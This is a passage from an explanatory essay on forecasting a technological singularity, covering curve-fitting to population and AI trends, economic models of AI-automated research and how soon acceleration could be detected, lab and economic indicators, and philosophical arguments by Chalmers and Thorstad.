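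The refit doesn't give a usable population near 2030, so Yakovenko adds an assumption. He replaces the remaining time in the hyperbola's formula, t\* − t, with √((t\* − t)² + 32²). A century before 2030 the 32 makes little difference. Close to 2030 it keeps the expression from reaching zero, so instead of going to infinity the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He chose 32 years to fit the data, and afterwards suggests that twice this figure, 64 years, is about a human life span, the time scale on which a growth process made up of human lives might be expected to change.

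The world's population has probably already passed Yakovenko's predicted peak of 8.23 billion. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses the United Nations figure of 8.23 billion for 2025 and its central projection of 9.66 billion for 2050. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the present population at around 8.3 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but probably not by enough to put the population below his peak. Zaccone and colleagues also fit the projection for 2025 to 2050 with an equation in which the growth rate depends on population, as in von Foerster's, but with the sign reversed, so that the growth rate falls as population rises.

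Even the date of 2030 depends partly on the choice of curve. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052 ± 10 years from a hyperbola-like curve with oscillations added. Their range begins in 2042 and von Foerster's ended in 2032, so the two don't overlap. This can happen because such a margin of error only measures how well the data determine the date, assuming the curve is the right one.

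A curve with a later date can also fit if its power k is higher. Yakovenko reports that when Johansen and Sornette fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, they got powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. He prefers 2030 because his formula for the peak can't fit the years after 2000 with either of the later dates, which is a good reason only if the peak is real. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), other researchers have reported powers from 0.7 to 1. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration that lets readers adjust the curve, finds a reasonably good fit by eye for a doomsday around 2100, with k = 1.17.

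*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) applies the approach of von Foerster and colleagues to estimates of world economic output from the year 1 to 1973. In the best-fitting curve, output is inversely proportional to the square of the time left until 23 July 2005, when it becomes infinite. Actual economic growth was unremarkable that summer.

### Five measures of AI and one date

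In February 2026 Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, tried the method on AI itself. The blog post collects five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- how many tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the number of research papers in the past year about "emergent" behaviour in AI, meaning abilities that appear without anyone having designed them
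- the share of code written by Copilot, an AI programming assistant

Pedersen fitted hyperbolas with a single shared date to all five measures, and the best date was infinitely far away. Straight lines fitted the data well, and a small piece of a hyperbola looks like a straight line when its singularity is very distant. A search for the best date up to a limit, such as 2100 or 2200, would therefore have returned the limit itself. Pedersen then fitted each measure separately. Four still gave no finite date, but the papers about emergence gave a Tuesday in 2034. The post states this date to the millisecond and includes a countdown.

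The analysis is partly a joke, and Pedersen calls it "unhinged". The Copilot measure could not have helped determine the date, because it has only two data points and a hyperbola with any date can fit two points perfectly. When a reader noticed that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them, ran the fit again and got the same date to the millisecond, because the scores had no effect on it.

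Fitting a curve this way will always produce a date, even when the data contain none. The only way to tell is to check whether the fit gets worse again at later dates. Pedersen did check, and reported that four of the five measures failed. But keeping only the measure that passed more or less guaranteed that there would be a date. With fifty measures instead of five, a few would probably have passed by luck.

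Pedersen's conclusion about AI is shakier. The post says that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. But an MMLU score can't go above 100 per cent, so it has to level off however good the machines become. Pedersen also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting it, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. If that measure looks straight, the number of tokens a dollar buys is growing exponentially, not at a constant rate. Taking the logarithm also changes the shape of a true hyperbola, so the test could easily have missed one. As with Hutter's chess programs, whether anything reaches infinity depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

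### The trend must break by then

Pedersen's explanation of the 2034 date is better than the date itself. The hyperbola for the number of papers goes to infinity on that date, which the real number can't do, so the date is the point at which "the model breaks". Either something new happens, or the excitement dies down and the hyperbola was wrong.

So if the curve is right so far, growth must leave it before the fitted date t\*, and may leave much earlier. World population left its curve around the turn of the century, more than 25 years before its fitted date, after just one more doubling from the 3 billion of 1960. The speed explosion, by contrast, stays on its curve until six weeks, or two minutes, before the end. A fitted date would be useful in that case, but we can't know that growth will stay on the curve for so long without knowing what limits it, and the curve contains no information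 about that.

The date also does not determine what comes afterwards, and forecasts based on the same hyperbola differ. Yakovenko has the population peak and then shrink. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza, whose formula Yakovenko also discusses, had it level off for good. Johansen and Sornette expected a transition to "qualitatively new behaviour", smoothed out over the years around the date, and thought that humanity might already have entered it. A hyperbola in some measure of AI ability would leave the outcome just as open, since its singularity could mark the arrival of superintelligence or a halt in growth because chip factories had run out of electricity.

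Failing to find a date doesn't rule out a singularity either. Four of Pedersen's measures show no sign of one, but the pattern of growth can change. A curve fitted in 1690 to Yakovenko's population estimates would have shown no singularity before the year 3130, and then a new kind of growth began around 1700.

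## Detecting an intelligence explosion while it is under way

Economists have an equation for technological progress that describes what drives the growth, which a fitted curve does not. In 2026 several researchers applied the equation to AI to work out how an intelligence explosion would unfold and how soon anyone could recognise one.

### A model of AI-driven research

Let A be the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, and let E be the effort that goes into research. Progress follows

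dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If it is less than 1, growth less than doubles because the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, once the technology is twice as good, the same researchers improve it at half the percentage rate because they have used up the easy ideas.

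As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them the laboratories hire. If AI does all of it, E depends on A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. So E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

and c is another constant. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. The net effect is a factor of 2^ε. If ε is positive, every doubling is quicker than the last by the same proportion, and A reaches infinity on a finite date. If ε is zero, growth is exponential, and if ε is negative, the percentage growth rate falls.

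In a September 2026 working paper, Alan Chan and colleagues put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so ε is 0.39. Each doubling then takes 2^−0.39, or about 0.76, times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, all the doublings together take 1 + 0.76 + 0.58 + … ≈ 4.2 years. But "an initial doubling time of one year" usually means that A starts out growing at the rate g = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per year, which would double it in a year if the rate stayed the same. The blow-up then comes after 1/(εg) = 1/(0.39 × 0.69) ≈ 3.7 years. This is sooner because growth speeds up during the first doubling, which therefore takes only ten and a half months.

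With ε = 0.1 and the same start, the blow-up would come after 14 years instead of 3.7. Researchers disagree about whether ε is positive.

### A range of dates

Real improvements come one at a time, and nobody knows when the next will arrive. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the model. Each improvement multiplies A by the same amount, and the wait for the next one is random, with an average that gets shorter as A rises. The paper uses Chan and colleagues' value of ε and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, for which the smooth equation gives a blow-up after 16.65 months.

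With or without randomness, the blow-up is certain if ε is positive and impossible otherwise. But its date depends a lot on whether progress consists of many small improvements or a few big ones. All times in the table are in months, and the last three columns concern the detection test described below.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average blow-up time | Range (5% to 95%) | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time of detection | Average time left |
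|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The date of the blow-up is harder to predict when improvements are few and large, because a single long wait at the beginning can delay it and a short one can bring it much closer. With hundreds of small improvements, the long and short waits mostly cancel out. The chance of a blow-up within a year is 14 per cent if each improvement doubles A, but practically zero if each raises it by 1 per cent.

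As the date approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms, but not in proportion to the time left. When improvements are doublings, the remaining time is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5 per cent chance of being less than 2.1 times and a 5 per cent chance of being more than 7.1 times. The 90 per cent range is therefore 2.1 to 7.1 years when doublings take a year, and 2.1 to 7.1 months when they take a month. A government that needed twelve months to respond, and wanted to be 95 per cent sure of finishing in time, would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months.

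All this assumes that the forecaster knows ε. Li and colleagues also tried a spread of values based on a published estimate, which gave a 74 per cent chance that ε is positive. Where it is positive, the median wait in the smooth equation is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, although each individual wait is finite, because values of ε just above zero give extremely long waits. Li and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts.

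### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues then imagined an unusually well-placed observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows how often they came at the start. The observer must decide whether the average wait between improvements stays the same, which means steady exponential growth, or each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next by a known fraction, ℓ. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

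When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed is roughly the cube root of 32.5/ℓ². This "cube-root law" follows from how quickly evidence accumulates. After k improvements, the rates at which improvements should arrive under the two possibilities differ by about kℓ. The evidence from a single wait grows with the square of that difference, k²ℓ², so the total evidence from n waits is proportional to n³ℓ². The observer can decide once this total reaches a certain level. If each improvement speeds things up by only an eighth as much, the observer therefore needs four times as many improvements.

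An explosion made of small improvements is much easier to detect. For 1 per cent improvements, ℓ is 0.0039 and the observer needs 130 of them, but they come quickly enough to leave about ten months' warning. For doublings, the observer needs only nine, but by then A has grown 512-fold and less than two months are left. For tenfold improvements, the average warning is about a week.

Real observers would do worse. They wouldn't know the initial rate, and Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that this would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60 per cent. They also wouldn't know when the acceleration began or the value of ℓ, and no fixed number of improvements is enough for every possible ℓ, because a slight enough acceleration looks just like steady growth. They would also be tempted to rerun the test after every improvement, which would make false alarms more likely.

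Even counting improvements is hard. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The release could be counted as 722 new ideas, 719, 372 or far fewer, depending on what counts as an idea. Real observers can, however, use information that the imaginary observer lacks, such as what researchers say about their own work.

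### Growth can accelerate forever without a singularity

A successful test of this kind would show only that progress is accelerating, and accelerating growth needn't have a finite-time singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of an AI measure, A, that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continues, A = exp(0.05t²), with t in months. Any curve of the form A = exp(ct²), with c positive, has a growth rate of 2ct, which rises forever, but A is finite on every date. Someone used to the standard model would wrongly conclude that the curve is a hyperbola and look for the date of its singularity. After ten years of Ord's pattern, A would have grown by a factor with 313 digits, which is absurd as a prediction but still finite.

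The standard model hides this possibility because it allows only powers of A. Ord considers any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f is positive, for which the time needed to reach infinity is

t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the present value of A to infinity

If f(A) = A², the integral is finite and there is a singularity. If f(A) = A log A, growth is doubly exponential, but the integral is infinite and there is no singularity. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, preferred A log A, and so doesn't expect a singularity in the mathematical sense, because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

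The integral runs over every future level of A, so measurements of A's past growth can't show whether the integral is finite. If each doubling of A has more than doubled the speed of progress, that is some evidence for a singularity, but slower growth at higher levels of A could still prevent one.

Delays are a more concrete obstacle. Li and colleagues show that if an improvement takes any fixed time to deploy before it helps with research, A never becomes infinite, however large ε is. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the same λ and β, the number of doublings so far itself eventually doubles every 6.4 months or so. (Diverting a constant share of the AI researchers to other work would only postpone the blow-up. To prevent it, the share would have to keep rising, to 47 per cent when A is ten times its present level and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times.)

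Ord reaches a more general result using what he calls the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once round the loop from an AI system to its improved successor. A singularity needs infinitely many generations within a finite time, so generation times must shrink towards zero, and quickly. It also needs A to pass every finite level eventually. Nothing else matters, which has some odd consequences:

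- If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A.
- If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new chip-making technology can take decades. He expects growth to accelerate while generation times fall, then settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off. He therefore suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times. These reports would be more useful than another point on a growth curve for judging how far the acceleration could go.

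None of this counts against an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### The choice of scale

The standard model measures A by efficiency. As Ord points out, it therefore describes an explosion of AI labour, not necessarily of intelligence. Measuring intelligence itself brings back the problem Hutter raised with his chess programs. Ord also usefully distinguishes the conclusions that depend on the scale from those that mostly don't.

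The strength of chess programs has risen in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. A logarithmic scale can therefore hide acceleration, but it can't hide a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

Other changes of scale, such as the one between Hutter's two chess scores, can remove a singularity. Ord warns that this applies to one of the most popular measures of AI progress, the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR. It is based on how long people need for the tasks that an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on that kind of task, but the system might still be poor at learning or at having original ideas. The measure also has a practical limit, because the longest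 tasks in the test take people 16 hours.

Straight-line trends also need to be read with caution. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a capabilities index, and the leading score on it has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If those points work like Elo points, this linear rise in the score means that the odds of solving a given hard problem have grown exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every year.

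### Signs in the economy

Economic tests avoid this difficulty because they measure money and output instead of intelligence. In 2021, the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, which he defined as a boundary beyond which AI makes economic growth rise rapidly. He proposed six indicators and concluded that the economic singularity "is not near". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks three of the six for the United States and explains why it leaves out the others. The readings below are from 1 July 2026.

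| Nordhaus's test | Why it matters | Tracker reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Otherwise a shortage of workers would hold growth back | None: hard to estimate promptly |
| Productivity growth rises | Better technology gets more from the same workers and machines | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Owners of machines and software earn more as these do more of the work | Strong evidence |
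| Capital rises relative to output | Machines can build up faster than the workforce | None: the ratio could also fall, if each machine produces more |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Computers and software become the main means of production | Mild on two measures, strong on a third |
| Unrecorded productivity growth rises | Official accounts may miss some of the gains | None: hard to measure |

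The tracker has twelve indicators, because it uses several measures for some tests and adds a few of its own. Two show strong evidence of a transformation. Four, including electricity generation and real interest rates, show mild evidence, and six, including overall economic growth and energy use, are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Even the two strong readings are poor evidence that AI has started something new. The lab uses data from before 2020 to simulate how each indicator might vary in normal times, and calls a reading strong if it falls in the top 5 per cent of the simulations and mild if it falls in the next 15 per cent. In an ordinary economy, about two or three of the twelve indicators would show mild or strong evidence by chance, fewer than the six that do. But the simulations hold each indicator flat at its 2010 level, so one that was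 already rising can reach "strong" simply by continuing to rise. The lab describes both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in fixed assets, as continuing a historical upward trend.

These tests would also detect an explosion late, because the tracker averages each indicator over a year, and the whole explosion takes about seventeen months in Li and colleagues' example. Interest rates might rise sooner, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless they get a high return. Rates are somewhat elevated now, but not clearly outside their historical range.

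### Measurements inside the laboratories

An explosion in AI research should show up first in the laboratories doing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's research its AI agents can do. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

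The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, while the failure rate fell by less than a third, from 77 to 54 per cent. These figures do not show acceleration, because two readings can show a rise but not whether it is speeding up. Better AI may not account for all of the rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

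If agents did 46 per cent of *all* research work instantly, which is a very generous assumption, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. At 56 per cent it would go 2.3 times as fast. Going from 89 to 99 per cent, also a ten-point rise, would raise the speed-up from 9 times to 100 times. Because most of the gain comes at the very end, the jobs that agents do worst matter more than the average, and an observer who waits for the average to look alarming may wait too long.

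None of the report's other figures on research effort gives a value for ε. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. This need not mean a huge rise in E, because running time isn't the same as useful work, and a company can also run more agents by buying more chips, which isn't part of the feedback loop. Estimating ε requires knowing how much faster research goes when the software becomes twice as good and computing power stays fixed. The interviews are at least as informative as the running times. The researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, but they said that the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The mathematical model's assumption that AI does all the research is still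 false, but perhaps closer to the truth than it was a few months earlier.

METR tried to measure the results of research rather than the effort. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying data inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The central estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration, and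 tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

This is much better evidence of acceleration than task success rates, since it compares two speeds. But a one-off doubling of speed would look the same as the start of an explosion. To tell them apart, METR would need a third period in which progress was faster still, and if improvements come in big steps, there might not be much time left by then. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

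In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Even a company that sets an early-warning threshold may not know whether its models have crossed it. Anthropic had such a threshold for the risks of automated research, and METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it by the middle of July.

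## The argument that a singularity is near

Nobody has yet measured an intelligence explosion in progress, so the claim that one is near has to rest on an argument. Chalmers gave the most careful version in 2010. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any human soon after.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will be superintelligence soon after.

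Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't imply that superintelligence is near. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Even if human-level AI had arrived in 2026, two further steps of thirty years each would put superintelligence in 2086. An argument for a singularity in the next few years must add that human-level AI is here or almost here, that the later steps take months or years, and that no defeater will intervene. Chalmers doesn't claim the last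 of these. His conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters, so it would still be true if every government banned AI research tomorrow.

### Is there human-level AI?

One of Chalmers's arguments for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaves like a brain would be a human-level AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that the brain is a machine, citing Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that thinking isn't a matter of following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that an AI needn't be an algorithm or follow symbolic rules, and that if brains do rely on quantum processes, engineers could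 build a device that uses them too.

There is now a better argument for the first premise, and it barely involves brains. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the main obstacle and that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. Laboratories have since found algorithms that work remarkably well without emulating anyone's brain. As of December 2026, AI systems prove new mathematical theorems, write software and carry out research tasks that would take a person several hours. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

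Progress on long tasks has also been quick. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR's longest time horizon for software tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, after METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, it was 3 hours 6 minutes.

The abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's agents, for instance, are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

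It is also unclear how much AI helps people with their ordinary work. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), people estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

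As with Good's definition, whether the first premise is already true depends on which tasks count. An average human can't prove a new theorem, but can learn many physical jobs that AI systems can't do. Chalmers's second premise has the same difficulty, since it assumes that AI first matches ordinary people and then surpasses the best ones. AI research is the task that matters for an intelligence explosion, and the third premise depends on what happens once AI can do it.

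### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence but objects to how fast its intelligence is supposed to grow after that. His main example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that a claim this strong needs very strong evidence and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

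This is a fair complaint about Bostrom's model, but Chalmers's argument assumes much less. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for an explosion. Twenty years is still well "within decades", so someone could reject every hyperbolic model and still accept Chalmers's third premise. At that rate, though, the singularity wouldn't be near in the sense that worries people in 2026.

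Chalmers supports the third premise with the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater, but his work led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important.

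Thorstad has two good replies. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his case can't show that returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. Second, Turing stood out for his ability to design computers, which isn't the same as intelligence. Some of his contemporaries may well have been more intelligent but unable to do the same work.

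Thorstad then gives several reasons to expect the returns to fall. One is that the parts of research that can't be sped up limit the pace of the whole. Even if nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous, research would be only ten times as fast as before. Many parts of AI research might stay slow, including building factories, generating electricity and mining materials.

But a tenfold speed-up would fit twenty years of AI research into two. A bottleneck of this size rules out infinite growth without making superintelligence any less near. If half of the work could not be automated, however, the same progress would take at least ten years.

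(Bottlenecks also expose a soft spot in Chalmers's definition. He admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the machines never had the capacity in the first place. If it counts as a defeater, no bottleneck can ever refute his third premise, but then the premise also tells us less about what will actually happen.)

Thorstad also cites physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces too much heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts show that chips can't keep improving in the old way, but not that the limit lies below superintelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on a tiny fraction of a data centre's electricity, and better software doesn't require smaller transistors.

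Thorstad also argues that extra computing power improves performance surprisingly little. He cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose in roughly a straight line. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

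The choice of scale explains part of this, as with Elo ratings in chess, though that explanation doesn't obviously work for weather forecasts. A more general answer is that models of an intelligence explosion require only that twice as much computing power can run twice as many AI researchers, not that it makes computers twice as clever. How much this speeds up research depends on how hard it is to find new ideas, which is the subject of Thorstad's strongest objection.

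### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and those that remain are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't make the remaining discoveries any easier.

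His most relevant example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to put in eighteen times as much effort to keep the doublings going.

This rise in effort counts less against an intelligence explosion when compared with how much the chips improved. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21.5 times in 43 years, a roughly three-million-fold improvement. An eighteenfold rise in effort over that period means that each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If every doubling had itself raised the effective research effort by more than 14 per cent, progress would have accelerated until it hit some other limit. Human researchers don't multiply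 when chips get better, so the industry had to keep hiring them. The figures from Bloom and colleagues explain why research by people slows down, but they don't show what would happen if the product did the research.

AI software can be tested in a similar way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast the software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and finds that the software has probably improved faster. As a made-up example, suppose that the efficiency of AI software triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, and that the pace of progress stays the same. Doubling the researchers is then just enough to offset the growing difficulty of making further improvements. Once the software does the research itself, tripling its efficiency triples the number of researchers, which more than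 offsets that difficulty, so progress speeds up.

During those years, laboratories hired more people but also bought far more computing power for experiments. If much of the progress came from those experiments, extra AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond software and models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one helps the others. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, economic loop. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive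 growth* states the condition more simply: each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that a singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. But AI wasn't doing all software research in December 2026, so the result isn't a forecast of a singularity by 2032. They also find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome as long as automation advances fast enough, but much of Thorstad's objection is to the assumption that it will.

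Trammell has found a gap in models like these. They assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. He asks us to imagine a factory that makes robots and wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to try out a change before they know what to change next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, would let more engineers work usefully at the same time. An explosion therefore depends on how quickly such tools improve:

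- If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Hardly anyone has studied which of these is true of AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He still thinks automating research will probably cause an explosion, but he doesn't think we can predict when from past growth rates.

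On balance, falling research productivity is a weaker objection than it first appears, because the models already include it and the available estimates mostly suggest that feedback could overcome it. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic supports the same conclusion, though Thorstad's complaint about Turing applies to it too. The evidence makes an explosion plausible but does not date it to within a decade.

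### The record of predicted dates

People have been predicting dates since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed.

| Prediction | Event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | By 2021 | Missed, after he had withdrawn it |
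| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity, with human–machine merger | 2045 | Open |

Yudkowsky got his date by extending trends in computer hardware. Chalmers notes that by 2010 Yudkowsky had marked the article as obsolete and no longer endorsed either the date or the argument. Vinge was at least right that no singularity would happen before 2005.

A missed date is stronger evidence against the method that produced it than about whether the event will ever happen. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave a 50 per cent chance to an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, 30 per cent to one in the following century and 20 per cent to none by 2100. When 2000 passed without one, this person should have doubled the two remaining probabilities, to 60 per cent for a machine in the twenty-first century and 40 per cent for none by 2100.

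A long list of failed predictions isn't very informative either. Until a singularity happens, every prediction whose date has passed must have been wrong, whether the singularity is one year away or a thousand. A date that keeps moving would be more damaging, as in Quiggin's example of fusion power, which is always twenty years off. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI hasn't moved. It was thirty years away when he announced it in 1999 and is about three years away now.

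If Kurzweil's estimate of 2029 turns out to be right, that won't fully vindicate his reasoning. Chalmers says the estimate relied on when people would be able to emulate an entire brain, and the AI systems of 2026 were developed by other means.

### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts made in 2026 seem to differ widely, partly because they are about different events. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a human.

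In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 10,980 adults and 1,334 members of staff.

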